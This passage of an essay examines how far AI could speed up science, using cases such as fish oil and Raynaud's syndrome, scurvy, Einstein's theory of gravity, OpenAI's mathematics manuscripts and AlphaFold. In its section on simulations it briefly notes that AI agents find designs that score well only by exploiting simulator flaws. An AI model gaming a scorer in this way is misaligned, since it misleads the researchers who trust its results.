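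An ideal reasoner also wouldn't wait to believe a theory before testing it. Suppose a trial costs $1 million, and the treatment would be worth $1 billion if the theory behind it were true. Even if the theory has only a 1% chance of being true, the trial is worth about $10 million on average. Scientific caution is a much better reason for withholding belief than for refusing cheap tests. Ulcer researchers could reasonably have doubted the bacterial theory in the 1960s, but somebody could have repeated Palmer's study with a different stain for very little money.

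### Whether AI would be less attached to old theories

An AI system has no reputation to protect and no rival to outlive, so it lacks some of the human reasons for defending a theory. But if it learned from the existing literature, it also learned the assumptions behind that literature. People may also use it mainly on questions that are easy to ask within the current theory.

The effect on which questions scientists choose may already be visible. Hao, Xu and colleagues studied 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences for *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024), which *Nature* later published. They trained a language model to recognise papers that used AI, and found about 311,000. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year and received nearly five times as many citations as those who didn't.

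To measure breadth, Hao and colleagues represented each paper as a point in a mathematical space where papers on similar subjects lie close together. They drew batches of papers that used AI and batches that didn't, and measured how far each batch spread. The AI batches were 4.63% less spread out, and this narrowing appeared in more than 70% of about 200 subfields. Scientists doing follow-up work also engaged with one another 22% less. The narrowing seems to happen mainly because AI needs data, so scientists who use it concentrate on subjects where data are plentiful.

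The 4.63% difference is small, and it compares papers that used AI with papers that didn't, not science before and after AI. AI papers made up only 0.75% of the total, so they can't yet have narrowed science as a whole by much. Most of them used older methods, such as programs that sort images into categories, and Hao and colleagues call their findings on recent language models preliminary. The incentive to move to data-rich topics is more worrying. If moving brings a scientist several times as many citations, many will move even if the field would learn more from a neglected topic.

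Narayanan and Kapoor fear that AI could also keep a bad theory going by making it predict well. Astronomers who put the Earth at the centre of the universe could match the motion of the planets by adding small circles, called epicycles, to their paths. Predictive accuracy alone gave little reason to abandon the model. Narayanan and Kapoor say that astronomers changed their minds because putting the Sun at the centre gave a simpler explanation, though Copernicus used epicycles too, and Kepler's later version with elliptical orbits was both simpler and more accurate. If a flexible AI model similarly makes a bad theory predict well enough, researchers may feel less need for a new one.

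In a more encouraging recent experiment, Prystawski, Mukherjee and colleagues (*AUTO-PSYCH*, 2026) had AI agents study why people see some sequences of coin flips as more random than others. The agents started with simplified versions of four theories from the literature. They then proposed new theories, designed experiments to distinguish between the theories, recruited participants online and analysed the answers. In each of three separate runs, they found a theory that fitted the data better than all four starting theories, though only slightly in one run.

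The team also tested the agents on simulated answers from theories that no psychologist would believe, such as one in which a sequence seems more random the more heads it has. The agents recovered these rules well, perhaps because they were simple. This suggests that AI can find a theory that fits the data even when the theory seems implausible. With real participants, though, the best theory was closely related to one the agents had been given, in which people compare a sequence with a typical random one. The agents improved an existing idea in a field where an experiment takes less than an hour, which is easier than abandoning an idea that has guided 30 years of slow and expensive trials.

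Many copies of one model could make entrenchment worse. DeBardeleben warns that agreement among models is weak evidence if they share training data and ways of failing. In the updating example, which assumes independent reports, a hundred copies could all make the same error, and anyone who counted their reports separately would become far too confident. Copies that instantly share every result also resemble Zollman's fully connected group, which sometimes abandons the better option after a few unlucky results.

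Unlike a university, an organisation that runs AI researchers could order a tenth of its copies to assume that the leading theory is false and work out what to test next, without any of them risking a career. DeBardeleben suggests using several models that start from different assumptions or methods. This would help only if the models really differ, and models that two companies train on the same papers may share blind spots.

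Researchers could test for such blind spots by training an AI only on papers from before 1980, then showing it the ulcer studies one at a time, in the order they appeared. If it recommended a better stain after reading Palmer, or an antibiotic trial by the time it reached the studies from 1984, that would be good evidence that AI can escape an entrenched model sooner than people did. The researchers would also have to include cases in which the new theory turned out to be wrong, because an AI that favoured every new theory would do well on the ulcer studies.

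## How much is lost because researchers do not know or understand one another's results

A scientist with no attachment to an old theory can still miss the evidence against it. The evidence may be unpublished, or in a journal she doesn't read. The method behind it may depend on a skill that no paper describes. Sometimes people lose knowledge that their predecessors used every day.

### Fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome

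People with Raynaud's syndrome lose blood flow to their fingers in the cold. In 1986 Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, proposed that fish oil might help them. He had no medical training and did no experiments. He got the idea by reading two sets of papers that did not cite each other.

*EpiphaNet* describes how he did it. He first searched for papers on Raynaud's and found a few reports that patients' blood was unusually thick and that their red cells did not bend easily. He then looked for papers on those properties of blood whose titles did not mention Raynaud's. Some reported that dietary fish oil makes blood thinner and red cells more flexible.

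Sometimes one group of papers links A to B, another links B to C, and nobody has linked A to C. The two links together don't prove that A affects C. For example, fish oil might thin the blood too little to help people with Raynaud's syndrome, or their thick blood might be a side effect of the syndrome and not a cause. In *Undiscovered Public Knowledge*, Swanson and Smalheiser (1996) present such links only as ideas worth testing.

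Doctors soon tested whether fish oil helps patients with Raynaud's. In *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989), 32 patients took capsules of either fish oil or olive oil. After six weeks, the typical patient on fish oil could stand the cold for 46.5 minutes before an attack, up from 31.3. Among patients whose Raynaud's was not caused by another disease, the researchers could no longer trigger an attack in five of 11 on fish oil, compared with one of nine on olive oil. Patients whose Raynaud's was caused by another disease did not benefit.

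The trial supports Swanson only weakly. The result, five of 11 against one of nine, favoured fish oil, but by an exact calculation, chance alone would produce a gap at least that favourable about 12% of the time. The researchers reported 5%. They were also interested in fish oil because it helps blood vessels cope with a poor blood supply, so they may not have needed Swanson's argument.

In 1988 Swanson found 11 indirect links between magnesium deficiency and migraine. A German doctor named Vosgerau had already reported in 1973 that magnesium injections quickly ended migraine attacks in ten patients. According to Swanson (2011), in *Literature-based Resurrection of Neglected Medical Discoveries*, other authors cited Vosgerau's report only twice in 15 years, then 14 times in the decade after Swanson drew attention to it. He guesses that earlier readers ignored it because they knew of no way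 for magnesium to affect migraine. By 1996 more than 12 research groups had found low magnesium in migraine patients or an improvement with treatment.

Nobody knows how many useful links remain undiscovered. Swanson counted 9,284 terms for diseases and 32,726 for substances in a medical index, which makes more than 300 million pairs. In a largely random sample of 846 pairs, a search of titles found no paper on 789 of them. Most of those pairs are surely unrelated, and it has been hard to pick out the related ones by computer. One automatic ranking in *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships* put fish oil 1,025th among the possible links to Raynaud's. A method that learned from examples, described in *Enhancing the accuracy of knowledge discovery*, raised it to 45th at best. A laboratory that tested candidates in that order would still run 44 other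 trials first, so part of what looks like poor communication is the ordinary work of testing ideas.

### Missing negative results

Suppose 20 laboratories test a worthless drug, and each has a 5% chance of a false positive. The chance that at least one of them gets a positive result is 64%. If only that laboratory publishes, readers see one success and no failures.

To measure how many results go unpublished, researchers need a list of studies that doesn't depend on publication. Drug companies must report their trials to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), so in 2008 Erick Turner and colleagues used its records to check 74 trials of antidepressants. The FDA considered 38 of them positive, and 37 of those were published in journals. Of the other 36 trials, 22 were not published, 11 were published in a form that made them look positive, and three were published as not positive. A doctor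 who read every published trial would have thought that 94% had succeeded, but the FDA considered only 51% of the 74 trials positive.

Besides the results that journals reject, some are lost because researchers never write them up. In 2014 Annie Franco, Neil Malhotra and Gabor Simonovits followed 221 survey experiments that a US programme had run for social scientists. The scientists never wrote up about two thirds of the experiments that found no effect, and some said they expected that no journal would publish them.

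Some journals now accept a study based on its plan, before anyone knows the result. Anne Scheel and colleagues found in 2021 that 44% of such papers in psychology supported their first hypothesis, compared with 96% of ordinary papers. Scientists may choose this route for their riskier ideas, which would explain part of the gap, but probably not all of it.

### Building a laser from written instructions

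In the early 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins studied British laboratories that were trying to copy the TEA laser, a new type of gas laser from Canada. He reported in 1974 that no team had built a working one from written instructions alone. Every team that succeeded had been in contact with people who had already built one, and talking to someone who had only read about the laser was not enough.

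Some of the builders withheld details from their rivals, but they also didn't know everything that made their own lasers work. Certain electrical leads had to be short, for instance. A team that copied the layout of a working laser got this right without realising that it mattered, but a team that followed the circuit diagram could easily put the parts too far apart.

Collins studied only a few laboratories and one device, but he later found a similar case. A group in Moscow had measured how long a sapphire crystal keeps vibrating, and for about 20 years physicists elsewhere could not match the result. A Glasgow group succeeded in 1999, after members of the two groups had spent time in each other's laboratories. The Brazilian teams that repeated biomedical experiments had the same difficulty. They said that only experience with particular cells or animals would have warned them of problems.

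Some of this delay is intrinsic, because learning a skill takes time however well people organise it. But much of the sapphire delay looks like friction, since researchers learned from a few visits what they had not learned from two decades of reading.

### How Britain lost the cure for scurvy

Scurvy, caused by a lack of vitamin C, killed huge numbers of sailors on long voyages. In 1747 the naval surgeon James Lind gave each of six pairs of sick sailors a different treatment, and the pair who ate oranges and lemons recovered best. The Royal Navy began issuing lemon juice throughout the fleet in 1795, 48 years later, and scurvy almost disappeared from its ships.

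In the 1860s the navy switched from Mediterranean lemons to West Indian limes. People used "lemon" and "lime" loosely and assumed that lemons prevented scurvy because they were sour. But lime juice contained much less vitamin C, and processing and storage destroyed most of what it had. For years nobody noticed, because steamships had made most voyages too short for scurvy to develop.

Scurvy broke out on a British Arctic expedition in 1875, although the ships carried lime juice. Many doctors concluded that citrus juice had never been the real cure, and the theory that tainted meat caused the disease became popular. British polar explorers were still getting scurvy in the early 1900s.

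Researchers began to relearn how to prevent scurvy in 1907, when Axel Holst and Theodor Frølich in Norway found that guinea pigs also get the disease. This gave researchers a quick way to test foods. In 1918 Harriette Chick and colleagues in London used it to show that lime juice protected far less well than lemon juice. At about the same time, their colleague Alice Henderson Smith searched old naval records and found that the "lime juice" used in the years when it prevented scurvy had mostly come from lemons.

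The navy had a cure but did not correctly understand why it worked, so it could not tell which changes would make it fail. A laser builder who doesn't know that short leads matter has the same problem when he rearranges the parts.

### Why the problem grows with the number of researchers

Among n people, the number of possible pairs is

n × (n − 1) ÷ 2

so ten people have 45 pairs and a hundred have 4,950. The table adds what this means for a scientist who has time to follow the work of 50 others.

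| Researchers | Possible pairs | Share of her colleagues she can follow |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | All |
| 100 | 4,950 | 51% |
| 1,000 | 499,500 | 5% |
| 10,000 | 49,995,000 | 0.5% |

The loss need not grow as fast as the number of pairs of researchers, because most pairs have no results that would be useful to each other. But as the number of researchers grows, a scientist who reads as much as ever becomes more likely to miss a relevant result. This problem differs from the burden of knowledge because she might understand the missed result immediately if somebody showed it to her.

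Specialisation is the usual remedy. Swanson and Smalheiser describe how a specialty that grows too large splits into parts, each with a literature its members can read. Among 100 researchers there are 4,950 pairs who could exchange results. If the researchers divide into ten groups of ten, there are only 450 pairs within groups. If one member of each group also exchanges summaries with a member of every other group, that adds 45 links, for a total of 495.

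The saving is real, but the remaining 4,500 or so pairs now depend on summaries, whose writers have to guess what strangers will need. Someone who summarised research on fish oil for doctors in 1985 would have covered heart disease but had no reason to mention cold fingers. A longer summary would leave out less but take longer to read. Swanson and Smalheiser therefore think the main growth is in unnoticed connections between specialties, which can multiply much faster than papers.

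### More papers for the same readers

Language models have made papers much easier to write. Liang et al. (2025) estimated that by September 2024 language models had altered up to 22% of computer science papers and up to 9% of papers in mathematics and the *Nature* journals.

*Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) examined 2.1 million preprints, which are papers posted online before peer review. The researchers used word patterns in the abstracts to detect when each scientist began writing with a language model. These scientists then posted 36% to 60% more papers, depending on the server, than similar scientists who showed no sign of using one. The increase was largest, up to 89%, for scientists with Asian names at Asian institutions, which suggests that writing in English had limited their output.

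The size of the increase is uncertain. A scientist who posts several papers in a month has more chances of triggering the detector, so her apparent starting date tends to fall in a productive period. Contaldi (2026) cites a critique that found the method shows a rise in output even with made-up starting dates. Kusumegi and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown cause and effect.

Perhaps more importantly, they found that among papers written without a language model, those with more complex prose were more likely to reach a journal or conference, while among papers written with one, they were less likely to. The pattern was the same in the scores that reviewers gave 7,243 submissions to ICLR 2024, a machine learning conference. Editors and readers used to get a little information about a paper's quality from its style, but now they have to examine the research itself. Lin, Zhao and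 colleagues (2025), in *Large language models reshape the language of science*, found a sharp rise in difficult vocabulary in 2024 across 21 million abstracts, although sentence structure became simpler.

Contaldi's own study counts submissions to arXiv, the main preprint server for physics, mathematics and computer science, rather than using detectors. An AI agent did the analysis and wrote the first draft under his direction. Submissions reached a record 40,363 in September 2026. Reading that month's papers at an hour each would take one person about 20 working years. Mathematics submissions, excluding those also listed under computer science, rose from 3,945 to 8,203 in a year.

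The increase began around the time companies released AI agents that can work unaided for long periods, and it was larger in theoretical fields than in experimental ones. This is what we would expect if AI speeds up reasoning and writing but not experiments, though the timing doesn't prove that agents caused the increase. Single-author papers in mathematics rose by 70%, so some mathematicians may be using AI where they once needed a colleague.

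Reviewers are under strain too. If a project takes 400 hours and three reviewers each spend six hours on the paper, reviewing is about 4% of the total effort. If AI cuts the project to 40 hours and the reviews take as long as before, reviewing rises to 31%. Submissions to ICLR, a machine learning conference, grew to more than 19,000 for 2026, and Pangram, a company that sells software for detecting AI text, estimated that about a fifth of the reviews were written entirely by AI.

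Publishers and servers have mostly responded by restricting what people can submit. In October 2025 arXiv stopped accepting survey articles and opinion papers in computer science unless they had already passed peer review. Since October 2026 it has limited each person to two new submissions a month. arXiv partly blamed a few people who submitted very many papers, but Contaldi attributes two thirds of the growth in mathematics to a larger number of authors. A monthly limit will do little about thousands of people who each submit one more paper.

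Another response is to use AI for reviewing. For its 2026 meeting, the AAAI conference gave papers an extra AI-written review that had no score or recommendation. AI reviews could reduce reviewers' workload if AI catches errors reliably, but the tests described earlier give mixed results.

### Answers that were already in print

AI also makes publications easier to find. After Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine Bing in 2023, people who came to arXiv through Bing opened books 26% more often, relative to people who came through Google, according to Kusumegi and colleagues. They also opened newer and less-cited papers, and scientists who wrote with language models cited slightly newer and less famous work. This is mild evidence against the fear that AI will lead everyone to read the same classics, although Hao and colleagues found that scientists who use AI concentrate on subjects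 with plenty of data.

The best-known case of AI finding lost answers involves the more than one thousand problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, which another mathematician, Thomas Bloom, lists on a website. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice-president at OpenAI, posted that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems on the list. GPT-5 had found papers that already solved them, and Bloom had marked them "open" only because he didn't know of a solution. Bloom called Weil's claim a dramatic misrepresentation, and Weil deleted the post.

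Researchers at OpenAI replied that finding the papers was hard and useful. A larger test by Tony Feng and colleagues later supported that view. They gave Google's Gemini 700 problems that the website listed as open and reported in 2026 that they could settle 13. Five of the solutions seemed new, and the other eight problems already had published solutions. Feng and colleagues concluded that these problems had stayed open because they were obscure rather than difficult. The search took a lot of experts' time, because about two thirds of the 200 answers that mathematicians graded were wrong, and most of the others solved a version of the problem that Erdős had not intended.

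Eight in 700 is about 1%, and GPT-5 had already found existing answers to ten others. This is one of the few available estimates of how often a known question has a forgotten answer. It is a minimum, because both searches could have missed some. It may also be a poor guide to other fields. Mathematicians watch these problems more closely than most, which should keep the rate low, but a proof from 1960 is still valid today in a way that an old medical study may not be, which could raise it.

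A case in biology is closer to Swanson's work. In 2025 José Penadés of Imperial College London asked Google's AI co-scientist how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria. Within two days it proposed the explanation that his team had spent about ten years establishing and had not yet published. New Scientist then reported that the system had received an earlier paper by the team that contained a key part of the answer. Penadés said that all the pieces of the answer were already in print and that the system had put them together.

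Whether these cases count as discovery depends on why one asks. An old proof is as useful as a new one to someone who needs a proof, but finding it should earn no credit in a test of whether AI can extend mathematics. Anyone running such a test should also worry about what Feng and colleagues call subconscious plagiarism, in which a model reproduces a proof from its training data as if it were new. Swanson and the co-scientist did more than retrieve an answer, because each produced a hypothesis that no single paper contained.

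### Results that nobody recorded

Even a reader who understood every available paper couldn't learn the results of an experiment that left no record, but could sometimes infer that results were missing. If each of a drug's ten published trials had only a 50% chance of detecting a real effect, the chance that all ten would succeed is about 1 in 1,000, even if the drug works. If all ten did succeed, there are probably failed trials that weren't published, but the reader can't tell what they measured or which patients they harmed.

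The navy's records contained a clue to scurvy, the switch from lemons to limes. A better reader could have found it as soon as the Arctic expedition came home in 1876 and formed a good hypothesis, but somebody would still have had to compare the two juices to test it.

AI's largest advantage is in future research, where it can keep records as it works. An engineer can save an agent's working state, including its failed attempts and unfinished plans, and start 100 copies from that point. A scientist cannot hand over a project this completely. The copies would still have to share what they learn afterwards, among as many possible pairs as in a group of 100 people. But they could read one another's notes much faster than people can.

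If AI agents also ran the laboratory equipment, their logs could include the length of every lead in every laser, even if nobody thought it mattered. Another system could then compare the lasers that worked with those that didn't, but it would miss anything no sensor had measured, such as grease from a technician's fingers.

DeBardeleben wants automated laboratories to keep records of failed and rejected experiments, including the conditions and the uncertainty, so that later systems don't repeat them. Yao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a New Paradigm of Scientific Discovery with Socialized Artificial Intelligence*, say that current AI research systems rarely do this or record the reasons for decisions. They are promoting their own system, so they have an interest in finding fault with others. Better software wouldn't solve the problem that Turner and colleagues found with antidepressants,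 because a company whose AI logs every failed trial can still keep the log to itself.

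## How far better reasoning can replace experiments

A reasoner can work out everything that existing data imply, but if two theories predict those data equally well, more thought can't show which one is true. To choose between them, she needs a new observation or another reason to prefer one, such as simplicity. How much this limits research depends on how often important competing theories fit the existing data equally well.

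Suppose a hospital gives a drug to every patient with the severe form of an illness and to nobody with the mild form. In its records, 60% of each group recovered. Perhaps the drug does nothing and severity makes no difference to recovery. Or perhaps the drug doubles severe patients' chance of recovery, from 30% to 60%.

Data change the odds between two theories only if they are more likely under one than under the other. Here the records are equally likely under both theories, so neither these records nor any number of additional ones of the same kind would change the odds.

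The reasoner can look for other grounds, but here they conflict. The theory that the drug is useless is simpler, but severely ill patients do worse in most other illnesses, which favours the theory that it works. She might also look for a month in which the pharmacy ran out of the drug. If only 30% of severe patients recovered that month, the files already contained the answer. Yudkowsky and Soares have cases like this in mind when they argue on the If Anyone Builds It website that enough thought can make a test unnecessary. But if the pharmacy never ran out, the files contain no severe patient who went without the drug, so she cannot work out from them how many would have recovered without it.

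### Choosing the next measurement

An experimenter can find out whether the drug works, which a million hospital records couldn't show, by withholding it from some severe patients chosen at random. A result of 15 recoveries among 50 untreated patients is nearly 10,000 times as likely if the drug works as if it does nothing.

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026) write in *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* that the old records AI could mine instead of running experiments establish correlations but not causes, and can't reliably predict results under new conditions without extra assumptions. Even the month without the drug helps only if that month's patients were otherwise like the rest. They still recommend searching old data, because discarding weak hypotheses this way takes few resources.

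Experimenters can also measure where theories disagree most. Suppose two theories agree about a drug's effect at low doses, but their predictions differ by one unit at a dose of 3 and by four units at a dose of 6. If measurement errors follow the same bell curve at both doses, the expected strength of the evidence grows with the square of the difference, so one measurement at a dose of 6 provides as much expected evidence as 16 at a dose of 3. Someone who only observes the doses patients happen to take might wait years to see a dose of 6. Even where experiments are still necessary, a better reasoner could need far fewer of them by choosing each one well.

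Simulations can partly replace experiments. Tomašev and colleagues want AI systems to use simulations to screen ideas before real tests, but warn that many only roughly match the physical process. A simulation also computes only the consequences of its builders' assumptions, so if they built it on one of two theories that fit the existing evidence equally well, its results will match that theory. AI agents are also good at finding designs that score well only because of a flaw in the simulator.

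### Einstein and general relativity

Yudkowsky's main historical example of reasoning from little data is general relativity, Albert Einstein's theory of gravity. In his 2008 essay *Einstein's Speed*, he writes that Einstein had almost no experimental data except a small unexplained shift in Mercury's orbit, and that, as far as Yudkowsky knows, Einstein used it only at the end. Instead, Einstein asked what a law of gravity would look like if it resembled the other laws of physics. Yudkowsky says Einstein completed this chain of reasoning over several years "without making any mistakes that would have required further experimental evidence" to correct.

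In Yudkowsky's account, Einstein reasoned from the known laws of physics. These laws have a common character, so studying some of them narrows the possibilities for the next. Yudkowsky imagines another Earth where physicists explain Mercury's orbit with one correction factor and the behaviour of clocks at high altitude with another, until somebody unifies the corrections in a single theory. People there would insist that nobody could have found the theory from Mercury alone.

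Einstein started from very few facts, but they were unusually precise and general. One was that all objects fall at the same rate, which the Hungarian physicist Loránd Eötvös had confirmed to about one part in 20 million. Another was the theory of electricity and magnetism, which rested on most of a century of experiments.

The rest of the history is messier than Yudkowsky suggests. Mercury's closest point to the Sun shifts by about 43 arcseconds a century more than Newton's theory predicts (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). Einstein told a friend as early as 1907 that he hoped to explain this shift. In 1913 he published a draft theory with the mathematician Marcel Grossmann. He and his friend Michele Besso calculated that it explained only 18 of the 43 arcseconds. Einstein didn't publish the result, and he kept the theory for two more years.

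Before the draft, Einstein had written down a nearly correct version of the equations in his notebook in the winter of 1912–13. He rejected it because he wrongly thought it clashed with Newton's theory for weak gravity and with the conservation of energy. He then devised an argument that equations of the right kind were impossible. He also believed that the draft theory treated rotation as he wanted, but the historian Michel Janssen has shown that he made calculation errors when he checked this in 1913. In autumn 1915 he repeated the check, saw that the theory failed, and went back to the kind of equations he had abandoned. In November he got 43 arcseconds for Mercury. He told the physicist Arnold Sommerfeld that the draft theory's failure with Mercury was one of his reasons for changing his mind.

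Yudkowsky is therefore wrong about when Einstein used the Mercury data, but his other claim holds up better than one might expect. Einstein could find most of his mistakes on paper, and no new measurement showed that he was wrong between 1907 and 1915. A reasoner who calculated more carefully might have saved two years. The Mercury data alone wouldn't have forced her to drop the draft theory, because some astronomers blamed the unexplained shift in the planet's orbit on dust near the Sun.

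A new measurement might have corrected Einstein sooner, too. His draft theory predicted that the Sun would bend passing starlight about half as much as his final theory does. The astronomer Erwin Freundlich went to Crimea to measure the bending during the eclipse of August 1914, but war broke out and Russia interned him. If he had succeeded, the result would have contradicted the draft more than a year before Einstein gave it up.

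Yudkowsky and Soares argue that waiting eight years for an eclipse test didn't delay any real progress, because the match with Mercury's orbit had already shown that the theory was right. The wait was eight years only if one counts from 1911, when Einstein first predicted how much the Sun bends light and got half the true value. The final theory was tested after three and a half years, in 1919. Yudkowsky and Soares are right that old data can be strong evidence. General relativity has no number that Einstein could adjust to fit Mercury's orbit, so a match from a wrong theory would have been a remarkable coincidence.

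They add that clocks on satellites could have tested the theory in less than a day, but physicists in 1915 had neither satellites nor atomic clocks. Thinking faster would have helped them invent both sooner, though they would still have had to build and launch them.

Simplicity was a less reliable guide than the story suggests. The Finnish physicist Gunnar Nordström had a simpler theory of gravity, which Einstein treated as a serious rival in 1913. It also made all objects fall at the same rate. But it predicted that light would not bend at all and that Mercury's orbit would shift slightly in the wrong direction. Observations could therefore distinguish the two theories, while physicists choosing by elegance would probably have picked the wrong one.

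Historians disagree about how much elegance helped Einstein. He later said he had found the equations by looking for mathematical simplicity. Janssen and Jürgen Renn argued in 2015 that he reached them mainly by repairing the physics of his draft, and afterwards exaggerated the role of mathematics. Einstein spent most of his last 30 years looking, with little experimental guidance, for a theory that would unify gravity with electromagnetism, and didn't find one. Yudkowsky himself warns that people remember those who guessed right from the least evidence and forget many who guessed wrong. Einstein's success shows that a very good reasoner can sometimes narrow the possibilities to a few theories with hardly any new data, but we can't infer from it how often this works.

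### Mathematics

Mathematicians can often state a problem, search for an answer and check it entirely on a computer. In the degree–diameter problem, they look for the largest network in which each point has at most a given number of links and any two points are within a given number of steps. With limits of three links and two steps, a point can reach at most three neighbours and six more points through them, so the network can have at most ten points, and a network of ten exists. Mathematicians have solved a few larger cases. For most pairs of limits, nobody knows the largest possible network, but a computer can easily check a proposed one by counting its links and steps.

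A public table lists the best known network for 126 combinations of links and steps. DeBardeleben counts 192 new records in it between January and 7 October 2026, affecting 80 of the 126 entries. He cautions that reporting in earlier years was incomplete and that the timing doesn't prove that AI caused the burst. Still, a burst is what one would expect if AI made networks easier to propose and they were already easy to check.

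On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. It had given the model about 4,000 open problems, and the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, its most expensive public service. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, the company published the results it judged significant enough, so these figures don't show how often the model succeeded. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, has asked OpenAI to publish the failures too.

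Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts within a day. A sign error had broken an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two depended on. The chance of an error like this rises quickly as a chain of reasoning gets longer. If each step is right 95% of the time, the chance that ten steps are all right is about 60%, and for 50 steps it is 8%. In other sciences, experiments catch some of these errors along the way.

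Mathematicians can instead use Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. At the end of November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported that about 42% of the main results had a Lean version, though that count may date from October. Sutherland expects most of the others to be correct or fixable, but thinks some will contain possibly serious errors. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts related to his specialty. He found seven relevant, and only one had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

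A Lean proof guarantees only the statement written in Lean, which may differ from the paper's. In September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, with a Lean proof. Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge and his colleagues found that the Lean proof and the paper don't match, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the Lean version does solve the problem. OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

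Even a correct theorem can fall short of what people wanted to know. On 26 October OpenAI said its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, exists in a mathematically rigorous form. This is part of another famous problem with a million-dollar prize. Peter Woit, who teaches mathematics at Columbia University, objects in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that the prize's official description requires an existence proof to also establish certain properties of the theory, which OpenAI's doesn't. In *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, he adds that the physicists who assessed the work for OpenAI mainly checked whether the Lean proof matched the claims in words.

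Woit is a harsh critic of the project, and he disputes what the theorem means rather than whether it is true. But interpreting a theorem is work that Lean can't do. If most of OpenAI's results hold up, mathematics will be the clearest case of better reasoning needing almost no experiments, and the main delay will be the time people take to work out what the machine has proved.

Even in mathematics, reasoning alone cannot settle every question. Kurt Gödel and Paul Cohen showed that the usual axioms can neither prove nor refute the continuum hypothesis, a claim about the sizes of infinite sets. To settle it, mathematicians would have to accept a new axiom, much as a scientist needs a new measurement to choose between two theories that fit the existing data equally well.

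### Protein structures

Proteins are chains of amino acids, and a protein's folded shape largely determines what it does. Measuring one shape by experiment can take months or years. AlphaFold 2, which Google DeepMind presented in 2020, predicts the shape from the amino acid sequence, often about as accurately as an experiment. DeepMind and its partners have since published more than 200 million predicted shapes.

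AlphaFold's prediction of protein structures is the best example of reasoning replacing experiments in biology, but it depended on many earlier experiments. Scientists published the first protein structure in 1958 and set up a shared archive in 1971. AlphaFold was trained on about 170,000 structures from that archive. Measuring one is often said to cost around $100,000, so replacing them all would cost about $17 billion. AlphaFold has produced more than 1,000 predictions for each of those measured structures.

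AlphaFold also used hundreds of millions of protein sequences from many species. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often comes with a matching mutation in the other, because otherwise the protein would stop working. Related sequences therefore contain clues about which parts lie close together. The clues were already in public databases, and earlier programs had used some of them, but AlphaFold extracted much more.

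A more capable reasoner with better methods or cheaper computing might have needed fewer of the measured structures, because in principle the laws of physics determine how most proteins fold. In 2011 a team at D. E. Shaw Research simulated the folding of 12 small proteins from a physical model of their atoms, using a computer built for the purpose. Larger proteins that fold slowly would have taken far too much computing, so the measured structures provided a shortcut to answers that existing knowledge already implied.

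AlphaFold's predictions still need checking. The main contest in protein structure prediction, which began in 1994, asks teams to predict structures that laboratories have measured but not yet published, so AlphaFold's reputation depends on new measurements. Experiments had determined the positions of 17% of the amino acids in human proteins, and AlphaFold raised the share with a known or confidently predicted position to about 58%. Much of the remainder has no fixed shape to predict. In 2024 Tom Terwilliger and colleagues compared AlphaFold's predictions with experimental data and concluded that they are valuable hypotheses that speed up measurement but do not replace it.

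Other fields may lack an equally good archive to learn from. Tomašev and colleagues give the example of crystals, where computers can now generate millions of new candidate structures, but laboratories still have to make the materials and measure them.

### Biomedical research

Most biomedical questions concern whole cells, animals or people, which nobody can yet simulate well. In *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?*, Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues (2025) estimate how much AI could speed up this work. They divide a project into nine tasks, from reading the literature to publication, and class carrying out the experiments as physical and the rest as cognitive. They suggest that current AI could make both kinds of task about twice as fast, and that future AI might make physical tasks up to 25 times as fast and cognitive tasks up to 100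 times as fast.

These figures come from 20 reported speed-ups in 16 publications, many of which concern one task under favourable conditions. In one, an AI system wrote encyclopedia-style articles in eight minutes, compared with 10 to 40 hours for human editors. In another, an automated chemistry laboratory ran 688 experiments in eight days, about 40 times the manual rate, partly by handling 16 samples at once. Handling samples in parallel helps when experiments are independent, but much less when each depends on the result of the last. Hebenstreit and colleagues recognise that speed and volume are different, but they still apply their 25-fold figure to the physical part of a project as if every step went faster.

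Their worked example is a 36-month project with 24 months of cognitive work and 12 of physical work. Three of the physical months are biological waiting, such as time for cells to grow, which they assume nobody can shorten. As Amdahl's law implies, that wait soon takes up most of the project's time as the other work speeds up. The table gives their result and two variations with different biological waits.

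| Biological waiting in the 36 months | With current AI | With the most capable AI |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18 months (2 times as fast) | 0.7 months (50 times) |
| 3 months | 19.5 months (1.8 times) | 3.6 months (10 times) |
| 9 months | 22.5 months (1.6 times) | 9.4 months (3.8 times) |

The estimate doesn't account for better reasoning replacing experiments. Hebenstreit and colleagues deliberately consider only faster versions of existing methods, because they think it is too hard to predict how far simulations could replace biological experiments. A better reasoner might also need fewer experiments. If choosing experiments well halved the three months of waiting, the project would take 2.1 months and go 17 times as fast.

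The team also asked eight senior biomedical researchers how the largest speed-ups would apply to projects they had led. Seven of the eight thought the figures were too high for carrying out experiments, and seven of the eight thought they were too high for generating hypotheses. All seven who answered about experimental design thought they were too high for that as well. Several found large gains plausible for ethics approval, writing and publication. One pointed out that taking blood from 200 people takes a certain amount of time, and another that an effect three months after a treatment takes three months to observe.

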